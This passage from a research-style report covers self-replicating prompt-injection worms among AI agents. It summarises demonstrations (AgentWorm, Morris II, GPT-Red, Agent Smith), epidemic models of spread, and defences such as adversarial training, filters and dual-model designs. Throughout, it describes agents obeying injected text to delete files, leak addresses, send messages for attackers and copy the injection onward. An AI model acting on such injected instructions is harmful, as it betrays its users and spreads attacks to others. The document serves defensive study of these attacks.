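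Hermes also opens the full text of a skill package only when the agent requests it. The harmful task therefore can't run until a suitable conversation comes up, which probably explains part of the drop. The researchers couldn't test the web route because Hermes blocks addresses on a local network. That restriction presumably wouldn't stop an attacker whose page was on the public internet.

The Hermes test shows that a person can rewrite a worm for another framework, and Zha and Wang showed that a worm can also spread between frameworks without being rewritten. They used three open-source frameworks, identified only as A, B and C because the developers hadn't yet fixed the flaws. An infected agent on one framework posted in a shared messaging channel, and an agent on another read the message, saved the injection and passed it on. The chain infected three agents. It worked because the injection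 was written in ordinary language, which all the agents could read regardless of the code they ran on.

Zha and Wang also wrote a program that searches a framework's source code for stored text that later returns to the model's context. It found 31 such carriers, with 11 in framework A, 12 in B and 8 in C. An owner who cleans one infected file may therefore leave a copy in another. Text from 26 of the carriers enters the context where the user's requests normally appear, and text from the other 5 enters as standing instructions. Agents obeyed text from the first group more often, although Zha and Wang give no rates. AgentWorm's results show that standing instructions can still be very effective.

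The worm completed its cycle in all three frameworks, infecting three agents each time. It needed no human action after the first message, because these agents run on a schedule, each time reading their list of pending tasks and acting on it. The infection spreads faster when agents run more often, so agents that run every few minutes could infect each other before anyone checks them. In one test, an agent that could only handle files and messages passed the injection to another that could run commands. The second agent then used its wider permissions to carry out the attacker's instructions.

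Both tested models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, obeyed the injection every time. However, both are small, older models, and Zha and Wang don't report the number of trials, so the results show that such a chain is possible but not how often it would work. They also propose a defence, RTW-A, that controls when an agent may re-read text from untrusted sources.

### Copies found by an automated attacker

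People designed the worms described so far, but in June 2026 an AI model called GPT-Red found some by itself. OpenAI had trained GPT-Red, which searches for weaknesses in other models, to write prompt injections. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the results on 25 September in a post titled *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*.

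In the simplest example, a user asked an agent to answer an email. Hidden text in the email made the agent reply in Spanish and quote the entire message, so the reply carried the hidden text to its recipient. In another example, a false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. In a third, which took several steps, the agent followed a series of Slack messages that drew it away from the user's task, and finally sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

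In the email and file attacks, the attacker and the victim were both research models based on GPT-5.4-mini. In the Slack attack, both were GPT-5.5, according to the Chinese trade report *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026). Small models are therefore not the only ones that copy injections.

Cross reports that OpenAI published the finding because it considered this type of attack new. However, Greshake and colleagues' test assistant had already sent an injection to people in its address book in 2023, and Morris II followed in 2024. The automated discovery is newer. OpenAI had made copying an explicit goal for GPT-Red, but a person no longer had to design the attacks. OpenAI now also uses self-replication as a goal when it trains its models to resist attacks.

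These examples show less about spread than AgentWorm does. In each one, a single agent copied the injection in a simulated environment, and no second agent read the copy and passed it on. The email example does show that a worm may not need a memory file or a change to the agent's instructions. The reply carries the injection and the next person's mailbox stores it, so discarding an agent's file changes after each session wouldn't remove the injection.

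### How close the tests came to real use

The demonstrations used different mixtures of real and simulated parts, and different events set each cycle in motion:

| Demonstration | Real parts | Simulated or scripted parts | What made an agent pass the injection on | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II | Enron emails and commercial models | The assistant and the delivery of mail | A user asking for a draft | 20 drafts in a row |
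| AgentWorm | OpenClaw's released code | The chat channels, the first infection and ordinary messages | Any message or visible action in a chat | Five hops |
| Zha and Wang | Three agent frameworks and their links to chat services | A closed test with the researchers' own accounts | A scheduled task or a new message | Three infected agents |
| OpenAI | GPT models | All tool calls | A user's request | One agent |

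No test combined real users, real channels and a long chain, because such a test might have released a working worm. Cohen and colleagues chose not to attack existing products for the same reason.

CBINEWS reports that, as of late September 2026, OpenAI had no indication that a self-replicating injection had played a part in any real security incident or appeared outside the company's training environments. The conditions for one already exist, because people run agents with default settings in chat groups where strangers can post.

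An attack on ChatGPT came closer to real use than these tests, although the agent didn't copy the injection. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a malicious email that made ChatGPT search the user's inbox for addresses and send them to the attacker's server. The server then mailed the same injection to every address. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Because the attacker's server made the copies, a guardrail like the Virtual Donkey would probably have missed the attack.

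## When does an injection spread through a whole population of agents?

A worm that survives five hops in a testbed might die out among thousands of agents or reach nearly all of them, depending mainly on its reproduction number. This is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects when all the others are still clean. If it is below one, each wave of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak fades, but if it is above one, the infection can keep growing until clean agents become scarce.

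### An equation for agents that chat in pairs

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) derives this threshold for agents that chat in random pairs. In each round, half of the agents ask questions and the other half answer. An infected questioner infects a clean answerer with probability $\beta$, but an answerer never infects a questioner. Each infected agent recovers with probability $\gamma$ per round.

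Let $c$ be the share of agents that are infected. In a random pair, the questioner is infected with chance $c$ and the answerer is clean with chance $1-c$, so a chat produces a new infection with chance $\beta c(1-c)$. There is one chat for every two agents, so new infections add half of that to the share in each round, while recovery removes $\gamma c$:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

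At the start, $c$ is tiny and $1-c$ is almost one, so the right-hand side is close to $(\beta/2-\gamma)c$. The infection therefore grows only if $\beta > 2\gamma$. The reproduction number gives the same threshold. An infected agent asks the question in half of its chats, so at first it infects $\beta/2$ others per round, and it stays infected for $1/\gamma$ rounds on average. Their product, the reproduction number, is $\beta/(2\gamma)$, which exceeds one when $\beta > 2\gamma$.

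Above the threshold, the infection levels off when recoveries balance new infections. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the lasting share:

$$c^* = 1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\beta}$$

Gu and colleagues also solved the equation for the time $T$ that the infection needs to grow from one agent among $N$ to a chosen share $c_T$:

$$T \approx \frac{2}{\beta-2\gamma}\left[\ln N + \ln\frac{c_T(\beta-2\gamma)}{\beta-2\gamma-\beta c_T}\right]$$

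The population size appears only inside a logarithm, so a thousand times as many agents add a fixed number of rounds.

With $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the reproduction number is 4 and 75% of the agents stay infected. Half of all agents are infected after about 24 rounds in a population of a thousand, and after about 47 in a population of a million. These times assume continuous growth. A round-by-round calculation gives 27 and 53 rounds, because the infection initially grows by 30% per round rather than the 35% implied by continuous compounding.

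The next table keeps $\gamma$ at 0.1 and lowers the chance of infection.

| Chance of infection per chat ($\beta$) | Reproduction number | Lasting share infected | Time to double at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 75% | 2.3 rounds |
| 0.4 | 2 | 50% | 7 rounds |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 20% | 28 rounds |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | Never |

A defence that halves $\beta$ from 0.8 to 0.4 slows the outbreak but still leaves half the agents infected, while a much smaller cut, from 0.25 to 0.2, ends it. Gu and colleagues propose judging a defence by whether it achieves $\beta \le 2\gamma$, but they don't establish how to build one that does.

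The equation describes averages in a large population. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2015) points out that an outbreak above the threshold can still die out by chance while only a few individuals are infected. In the continuous version of this model, the chance of extinction from a single infected agent is one divided by the reproduction number, or 25% in the example. An attacker who infects ten agents at the start reduces the chance of extinction to about one in a million.

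### Up to a million simulated agents

Gu and colleagues tested the equation with an image instead of text. Each agent ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that can read pictures, and had an album that held ten pictures. In every chat, the questioner chose a picture from its album and asked about it, and the answerer stored a copy. Gu and colleagues altered one picture so that agents would tend to choose it and then write a particular harmful sentence. New pictures pushed out the oldest, so an agent could lose the altered picture and recover.

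The researchers put the picture in one agent's album in a population of 256, and nearly all the agents were infected by the 24th round. In a population of a million, nearly all were infected within 27 to 31 rounds, but to save computing time, the researchers started that simulation with 1,024 infected agents, about one in a thousand. The simulation therefore didn't test the equation's prediction of the extra time needed to grow from one infected agent to a thousand.

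Ordinary injections infected none of the 256 agents. The researchers tried both putting readable instructions in a picture and planting text in an agent's chat history, but neither made even the first agent produce the harmful sentence. An attacker who hijacks one agent per round with an attack that doesn't copy itself could reach at most 32 of the 256 agents in 32 rounds. That is linear growth, whereas the altered picture spreads exponentially. The failed injections were handwritten and aimed at an early model, so their failure is weak evidence about later worms such as AgentWorm, which spread by text.

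Smaller albums, which made agents forget pictures faster, slowed the spread of the altered picture but didn't stop it. When each album held only two pictures, 90% of the agents showed the harmful behaviour at the same time after about 23 rounds, compared with 16 to 18 rounds when albums held six or ten. Recovery may have been less effective than a constant $\gamma$ implies, because an agent could receive a new copy of the picture before it lost the old one.

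Mixing two models didn't stop the spread either. In one test, half the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP, and a picture prepared against both models infected almost all of the agents. The test doesn't show how well a picture prepared against only one model would spread in a mixed population.

### A town where memory decided the outcome

Lee and Tiwari ran a text-based simulation of a small town where 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs. They infected one agent by replacing its standing instructions. From there, the injection could spread only through conversation.

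| Agents in the town | Turns until all were infected |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 6.3 |
| 30 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 10.7 |

A town five times as large took only 2.3 times as long to infect. Infection time grew much more slowly than the population, but the growth doesn't closely fit a logarithm. Under the equation for paired chats, each doubling of the population should add the same number of turns, but going from 10 to 20 agents added 1.6 turns and going from 20 to 40 added 3.4.

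The injection spread only when agents retrieved it from memory. Before speaking, each agent retrieved the three memories with the highest combined score for relevance, recency and importance, with importance rated from 1 to 10 by a language model. GPT-4o rated the plain injection 1.94 on average, but 10 when the researchers added text that manipulated the rating. Without that text, the infection died out after three turns in towns of every size tested.

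The agents, their model and their pattern of conversation were the same in both versions. Ordinary events displaced the plain injection from the agents' memory, so infected agents stopped passing it on before they had each infected an average of one other agent. A developer could use the same effect for defence by preventing text from influencing its own importance rating, although an attacker might then try to make the injection look relevant to more conversations.

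### Contacts per agent

Random pairs are a special case of a more general rule. In a population where everyone has the same number of contacts $k$, Pastor-Satorras and colleagues give the reproduction number as the number of contacts times the rate of transmission per contact, divided by the rate of recovery:

$$R_0 = \frac{k\beta}{\gamma}$$

Paired chats fit this formula with $k = 1/2$, because each agent asks the question in half of the rounds.

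Suppose many small firms use mail assistants like the building firm's. An infected assistant has a 2% chance per day of infecting each firm it regularly writes to, and owners clear 10% of infections per day. Each regular contact then adds 0.2 to the reproduction number, $R_0$. If $R_0$ is below 1, one infection leads to an average of $1/(1-R_0)$ infections in total, counting the first. If $R_0$ is above 1 and assistants can be infected again after cleaning, the share of assistants infected settles at $1-1/R_0$.

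| Regular contacts per assistant | Reproduction number | Average result of one infection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | About 2 infections in total |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 infections in total |
| 6 | 1.2 | 17% infected, unless it dies out early |
| 10 | 2 | 50% infected, unless it dies out early |
| 20 | 4 | 75% infected, unless it dies out early |

If each assistant has four contacts, the infection dies out after a handful of cases. With six contacts, the same infection can persist in a sixth of all assistants, or nearly 6,700 in a population of 40,000. Going from ten contacts to twenty multiplies the infected share by only 1.5. Added links therefore do the most harm when they move a population across the threshold above which the infection persists. That threshold depends on the rates of transmission and recovery, so it can't be found by counting links alone.

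Unlike adding links, adding agents doesn't always raise the reproduction number. If every new firm writes to four others, the number stays at 0.8 however many firms join. But if all the agents read one shared channel, each newcomer becomes a contact of everyone already there. At these rates, the reproduction number would pass one when the seventh agent joined, although the formula is only a rough guide for such a small group.

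Agents may also be connected in ways their developer never planned. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined how public projects run several test agents in parallel. In one project, the researchers started two supposedly separate containers with the default settings and passed information from one to the other through a shared network. Switching off the second container's network access closed the route. The researchers supplied the address themselves, so the test showed that a link existed but not that agents would find it.

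They then measured how readily an agent continues another's harmful work. Four systems took harmful actions in 0 to 5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40 to 95% after the researchers inserted an unfinished harmful task into their context. An agent that almost never starts such an action may still be easy to infect, so its behavior in isolation is weak evidence about $\beta$. The researchers didn't observe an infection spreading from agent to agent by itself, and inserted work history may be more persuasive than an ordinary message.

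### Why a few busy agents matter so much

Agents rarely have equal numbers of contacts. A coordinating agent or a busy company's mail assistant may exchange messages with hundreds of others, while most agents deal with only a few. Such an agent, called a hub, is more likely to catch an infection and can also pass it to more agents. In networks where contacts are otherwise random, Pastor-Satorras and colleagues give this threshold:

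$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma} > \frac{\langle k\rangle}{\langle k^2\rangle}$$

Here $\langle k\rangle$ is the average number of contacts and $\langle k^2\rangle$ is the average of its square, which gives hubs much more weight.

In a network of 1,000 agents with four contacts each, an infection can spread only if $\beta/\gamma$ is above 1/4. If 950 of the agents have two contacts each and the other 50 have 42 each, the average is still four, but $\langle k^2\rangle$ rises from 16 to 92, so the threshold falls to 1/23. An infection with $\beta/\gamma = 0.1$ would die out in the even network but could spread in the uneven one, although both have 2,000 two-way links.

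In very uneven networks, the threshold approaches zero as the network grows, but a weak infection doesn't always reach most of the population. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues show that just above the threshold, the share of the population that stays infected rises very slowly in such networks, and that in some of them the infection may persist only around the largest hubs.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) found a similar pattern for false claims, which spread without an attacker. Six agents answered quiz questions over five rounds and read one another's answers. The effective reproduction number of a false claim was 1.08 on average and 1.21 in the network with the most pronounced hubs. A defence that checked claims and isolated unreliable agents lowered these figures to 0.81 and 0.92. This cut of about a quarter was enough to bring both figures below 1 because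 they were only slightly above it without the defence. Six agents are too few to test the theory for large networks.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) report larger numbers in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They simulated 10,000 agents that had already agreed on one of two words. Pairs of neighbours met repeatedly and tried to choose the same word, and each agent remembered its last five meetings. They replaced some agents with stubborn ones that always used the other word, and looked for the smallest share of stubborn agents that would change the whole population's choice at least half the time.

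| Position of the stubborn agents | Very uneven network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| At the hubs | 3% | 6% |
| Chosen at random | 16% | 13% |
| At agents with few contacts | 35% | 15% |

These figures are medians across four models and eleven word pairs. In the very uneven network, an attacker who controls the hubs needs a sixth as many agents as one who picks agents at random.

This threshold differs from an epidemic's because stubborn agents don't make others stubborn, and an ordinary agent changes its word only after meetings that favour the new one. A few stubborn agents therefore usually have no effect, whereas one self-replicating injection can start an outbreak. Passaro and colleagues also represented each agent by a table of response probabilities taken from a language model, because running 10,000 live models would have been too expensive. Their results are useful mainly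 as evidence that the position of stubborn agents can matter more than their number.

Assuming that every agent can meet every other may overstate or understate the share of stubborn agents needed to overturn the word a population prefers. With Phi-4, the share needed was 29% when all agents could meet, but only 13% when each had four fixed neighbours. With Llama 3.1, it was 24% when all could meet and 31% with four fixed neighbours. The stubborn agents were placed at random in both comparisons.

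### AgentWorm among 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues used AgentWorm's measured success rates in an epidemic model to project the worm's spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each infected agent meets five others per cycle of interaction. On Minimax-M2.5, the most vulnerable of the five models tested, the worm succeeded in 84% of trials, so each infected agent would initially infect $5 \times 0.84 = 4.2$ others per cycle. On Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant, each would initially infect 2.

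These figures are called reproduction numbers, but each counts only the infections an agent causes in one cycle. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. In that time, an infected agent on Minimax-M2.5 that kept meeting new clean agents would infect 84 of them.

Their projection converts the rates per cycle into continuous ones. With $a$ for the success rate and $\gamma$ for the share of infected agents that owners clean per cycle, the lasting share is

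$$c^* = 1 - \frac{-\ln(1-\gamma)}{\ln(1+ka)}$$

When 5% are cleaned per cycle, 95 to 97% of the agents stay infected, depending on the model. When half are cleaned, 37% stay infected on Kimi-K2.5 and 58% on Minimax-M2.5.

The result also holds without the conversion to continuous time. Suppose that in each cycle, every clean agent meets five random others, and then half of the infected agents are cleaned. On Kimi-K2.5, the infected share eventually alternates between 69% just before each cleaning and 34% just after. On Minimax-M2.5, it alternates between 96% and 48%. The projected figures lie between these extremes.

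The success rate matters more, and the projection uses the rates that AgentWorm reached after retries. If half the infected agents are cleaned per cycle, allowing only one attempt per target would cut the share of agents that stay infected from 37% to about 7% on Kimi-K2.5, but only from 58% to 51% on Minimax-M2.5. The drop is larger on Kimi-K2.5 because it is much closer to the threshold.

However, the projection leaves out asymptomatic carriers, which spread the worm without running its harmful task. Counting them raises the lasting share on Kimi-K2.5 from 37% to about 48%.

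In Zhang and colleagues' model, frequent cleaning can prevent a widespread infection if owners clean more than 67% of infected agents per cycle on Kimi-K2.5, or more than 81% on Minimax-M2.5. This contradicts their conclusion that frequent cleaning can't prevent one. Whether cleaning that many agents is realistic depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the projection doesn't specify. Cleaning half of all infected agents would be very difficult every few minutes, but perhaps not every month.

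### Constant contacts and equal mixing

Nobody has measured whether five contacts per cycle is typical for OpenClaw agents. In Zhang and colleagues' projection, with the average success rate of 63% and half the infected agents cleaned, the worm dies out at one contact per cycle. At two contacts, about 15% of the agents stay infected.

The projection also gives every infected agent five new, random contacts in each cycle, whereas real agents probably meet the same group repeatedly. An agent in a chat group of six has only five others to infect, and one of them may have infected it. Once the whole group is infected, the worm can spread further only through a member that also belongs to another group. Repeated meetings do, however, give the worm more chances to infect a resistant agent or reinfect a cleaned one.

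The simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* come closer to this pattern, because people's assistants exchanged files according to fixed workflows. In the larger populations, the attack reached 60 to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight hops. A few assistants infected many others, and the reproduction number fell below one as clean assistants became scarce. The total number infected grew roughly linearly, rather than at the exponential rate that equal mixing would produce.

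The smaller workflows suggest that more activity could push such a population past the threshold. An assistant received an average of 1.2 files from other assistants in the lightest workflows and 4.6 in the busiest. When a GPT-5.6 Luna assistant read one infected file, it became infected about a quarter of the time. If assistants send as many files as they receive, an infected assistant would infect about 0.3 others in the lightest workflows and 1.2 in the busiest. These are rough upper estimates, because an assistant infected halfway through a workflow has already sent some clean files.

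Tests of the equations against recorded attacks are still very small. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted infection and recovery rates to attacks on teams of five agents over five rounds. Even a close fit to so few points would be weak evidence of how an injection spreads among 40,000 agents.

### Mixed models and changing defences

Each of AgentWorm's projected curves assumes that all agents behave alike, and most of the curves represent a single model. If the five tested models were equally common and evenly mixed, their average success rate of 63% would give 3.15 new infections per cycle. But users of the same model may be clustered. In a company that runs only Minimax-M2.5, the worm would produce 4.2 new infections per cycle, and the company's agents could keep reinfecting neighbouring agents.

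Zhang and colleagues also assume in their model that a cleaned agent keeps its old settings and can be infected again. But an owner who removes a worm might also enable the sandbox, which stopped AgentWorm from storing itself in the researchers' tests. If agents gain lasting immunity this way, the model's equations change. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues explain that an infection that leaves its victims immune always dies out eventually, though it may infect a large share of the population first.

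The worm can die out even if some agents aren't immune, because some of an infected agent's contacts are with immune agents, which it can't infect. On Minimax-M2.5, with half the infected agents cleaned per cycle, the outbreak would end if more than 76% of all agents had the sandbox enabled from the start. With only 5% cleaned per cycle, almost 99% would need it. Hardly any OpenClaw users seem to enable the sandbox now.

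An attacker might also adapt by rewriting the worm after a developer blocks one version. The equations can represent such changes with new values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, but they can't predict who will act first. The projected lasting share of 37 to 58% assumes that owners clean half of the infected agents in every cycle and never change a setting.

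## Can more resistant models offset a growing number of inputs?

Besides changing settings, an owner can switch to a model that obeys fewer injections. This lowers the chance that a single exposure succeeds, that an injection survives a hop, and that an infected agent infects the next one. It makes up for the extra text that a growing network reads only if the success rate falls far enough and stays low once attackers adapt to the new model.

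### Training and filtering

Developers have two main ways to lower the attacks' success rate. In adversarial training, they attack the model during training and reward it for ignoring the injected instructions. They can also add a filter, a separate program that flags or removes incoming text that looks like an injected instruction before the agent acts on it.

A trained model still has to follow some requests in its data, such as routine ones from the building firm's customers, and ignore others. Developers can add a filter without retraining the model, but the filter raises more false alarms as it checks more text. Paul and Nandy's classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text. At that rate, a filter for a mail assistant that reads 10,000 messages a year would raise about 230 false alarms, roughly one per working day, and each new source would add more.

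Anthropic combines both methods with a check on actions. According to the *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, uses a set of detectors to inspect what tools return and a classifier to block tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both.

Suppose an injection works on a model 4% of the time and gets past a filter 10% of the time. If the two defenses fail independently, the attack succeeds 0.4% of the time. If wording that works on the model also tends to get past the filter, the rate could be as high as 4%, the same as with no filter.

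### GPT-Red

Adversarial training needs a large supply of strong attacks, which human testers are slow to produce. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company trained GPT-Red, the model that also found self-replicating injections, to write them:

1. OpenAI built a large set of realistic scenarios. Each specifies what GPT-Red may alter, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counts as a successful attack.
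2. GPT-Red writes an injection, observes how a defending model responds, and tries again.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward when the defender fails. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
4. GPT-Red and a varied group of defenders learn at the same time. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied ones.

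The defender can't win by refusing everything, because it also has to finish its task. After GPT-Red's training ended, OpenAI used its injections to train GPT-5.6. The company keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on a copy of the competition environment that Dziemian and colleagues had used. Both attacked GPT-5.1, an older model, in scenarios that were new to GPT-Red. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. These percentages don't show how often a single attack works.

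GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test than the company's best released model from four months earlier. It failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. One type of direct attack, which fakes a model's written reasoning, had worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI says only that its success rate against Sol is "below 10%". A low average failure rate can therefore hide one type of attack that works much more often, and an attacker who finds it will use it repeatedly.

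### Current rates for indirect injection

Sol did less well against indirect injections, the kind that increase with the number of sources an agent uses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. The attacks' average success rate per attempt therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of the earlier rate.

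The improvement was smaller on attacks written by people. The security firm Gray Swan tested both models on 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. With 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. If the attempts had been independent and each as likely to succeed as in OpenAI's own test, these figures would have been 44% and 3%.

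Astra's advantage over Sol was about threefold in Gray Swan's test, while OpenAI's rates would imply a fourteenfold advantage. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds can't exceed the sum of the chances for each attempt, so attacks on Astra in Gray Swan's test must have succeeded at an average rate of at least 0.57% per attempt, nearly three times the rate in OpenAI's test. A likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against automated attackers similar to the one in its own test.

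Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 is its most resistant model so far on a Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios, in which attacks try to cause irreversible harm such as data theft, data destruction or unintended payments. In the test, as in the released product, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead when a blocking classifier intervenes.

According to VentureBeat, attackers given 200 attempts against the older Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface succeeded 78.6% of the time. With added safeguards, they still succeeded 57.1% of the time.

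Google also trains its Gemini models to resist attacks and surrounds them with other safeguards, which it calls defence in depth. In Sakib and colleagues' tests, the older Gemini 3 Flash resisted most injections in tool outputs but few in tool descriptions. These companies' rates are not directly comparable because the attacks, channels and numbers of attempts differ.

### How many attacks until an even chance?

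The formula for at least one success can be turned round to find the number of independent attacks that gives an attacker an even chance:

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{0.69}{p}$$

| Success rate per attack | Attacks until an even chance | Chance of at least one success in 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 18 | 98% |
| 0.63% (a sixth of Sol's rate) | 110 | 47% |
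| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 330 | 19% |

When $p$, the chance that an attack succeeds, is low, halving it offsets a doubling in the number of attacks. If OpenAI's rates held, a firm that moved from Sol to Astra could face about 18 times as many injections before its risk returned to the old level. At the 0.57% rate implied by Gray Swan's test, the chance of at least one successful attack would reach 50% after about 120 attacks.

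The assistant in the earlier example reads 10,000 messages a year, and one in a thousand carries an injection. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year would be 31% with Sol and 2% with Astra. Adding sources that strangers rarely write to would barely change these figures, but adding a public inbox that attracts many attacks could raise them a lot.

A firm gets the full benefit of more resistant models only if it upgrades every agent that reads outside text. Suppose eleven of its twelve agents have Astra's attack success rate, one still has Sol's, and each receives one attack. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 6%. The agent that wasn't upgraded accounts for more than three-fifths of the expected successes, so upgrading it would help more than improving all the others.

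A more resistant model can reduce a worm's spread by more than it reduces the chance of each infection, because the worm dies out if its reproduction number falls below 1. In the earlier example of mail assistants with twenty regular contacts, the reproduction number was 4 and three-quarters of the assistants stayed infected. If each contact became six times less likely to pass on the infection, the reproduction number would fall to 0.67, and one infection would lead to about three in total, including the first. The worm could then persist only if each assistant had more than thirty contacts.

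### Why a test rate is not the chance of a breach

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out that OpenAI's percentages measure how often attacks succeed in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in use. Every test attempt contains an attack written by GPT-Red, a model trained at great expense. Most real senders are harmless, and many real attackers are probably less skilled than GPT-Red, so the test rate may overstate the risk to an ordinary user. In a finished product, a confirmation request or a limit on the agent's tools may also stop an attack after it has fooled the model.

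The rate can also understate the risk, because a model may behave very differently in a setting the test doesn't cover. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task without internet access but let them reach a simulated message board, where posts encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of samples, although only 3.77% of indirect injections had succeeded against it in the other test. Astra used the board in 27% of samples but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had revised this test repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use. But it suggests that a rate measured on emails and web pages may not predict how a model responds to messages that appear to come from other agents.

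An average success rate also doesn't measure whether agents fail together. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.21%, about two agents would obey it on average. But if all the agents run on the same model, a rare email that works could fool nearly all of them.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that most filters and trained defences fail once attackers design attacks to get past them. OpenAI's results give this some support, since GPT-5.1 looked fairly safe against human testers but not against GPT-Red.

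The low rates for newer models also come from tests in which attackers couldn't adapt to the model being tested. GPT-Red had finished its training before OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, so an attacker trained specifically against GPT-5.6 might do much better. OpenAI reports that continuing this kind of training revealed new threats that could break existing models, and that further training made its models more resistant to those too. Gray Swan's attacks came from competitions held up to April 2026, months before Astra's release, so the attackers couldn't adapt them to Astra either.

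The laboratories reply that several layers of defence, improved continuously, make attacks harder and more expensive, though they don't claim that any single layer will hold. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company applies this to its browser agent. An automated attacker tries each injection on a simulated copy of the agent and reads the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one attack it found, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks and used the results to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. Google DeepMind also tests its models with adaptive attacks, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains.

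This reply is strongest when an attacker has to test attacks on the victim directly. If a stranger had to send the building firm 330 malicious emails for a 50% chance of success, the manager or the company that supplies her assistant would have many opportunities to notice. The supplier can also use detected attacks in its next round of training.

But an attacker who can practise elsewhere may need to send only one email. OpenAI demonstrated this on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red first tested its attacks on a close simulation and then used them on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. An outsider could buy the assistant that the building firm uses and rehearse in private. His copy would not have the firm's own instructions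 and records, so some of his attacks would still fail.

The cost of finding a working attack also matters less as more people use the same agent. An attacker who spends $10,000 on an injection that works against one small firm will probably lose money, but if it works against a thousand firms, he has spent $10 on each. As similar agents become more common, they can therefore offset part of the cost that better training adds for attackers.

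OpenAI considers prompt injection, like online scams, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises people to keep the browser agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need. An agent logged out of a bank account can't make a payment from it, even if it follows an injected instruction to do so. Some developers apply the same principle through system designs that don't rely on the model's judgement.

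## What does it achieve to separate the model that plans from the model that reads?

An injection works because the same model reads outside text and chooses the next tool call. A dual-model design splits these jobs between one model that plans and never sees untrusted text and another that reads that text and has no tools. The design assumes that the reading model will sometimes obey an injection, and limits what an attacker gains when it does.

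### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model that takes the user's request and can call tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them in named variables. If the building firm's manager asks for a summary of her latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and have it summarised. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary and displays it. The privileged model sees only the names of the variables.

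The quarantined model's output can safely reach the privileged model if it must be one of a few fixed categories, such as "invoice" or "enquiry". The controller can check that the answer is on the list, and a category name can't contain an injection. Willison nevertheless called his solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and worse to use, and a single programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model.

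*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes f-secure, a system that gives the planner more data. It marks every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and a security monitor passes only the trusted data to the planner. In one test, a user asked the system to read emails about budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeded $1,000. The search returned two budgets from colleagues and an attacker's email with instructions to forward them. The planner received the two budgets but not the attacker's email. When f-secure combines trusted and untrusted data, such as by merging an outside file into a trusted one, it marks the whole result as untrusted.

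Wu and colleagues prove that untrusted data cannot affect the plan. Let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be two collections of information with the same trusted data but any untrusted data. For every request $q$ and every sequence of steps $\pi$,

$$\Pr[\pi \mid q, Q_1] = \Pr[\pi \mid q, Q_2]$$

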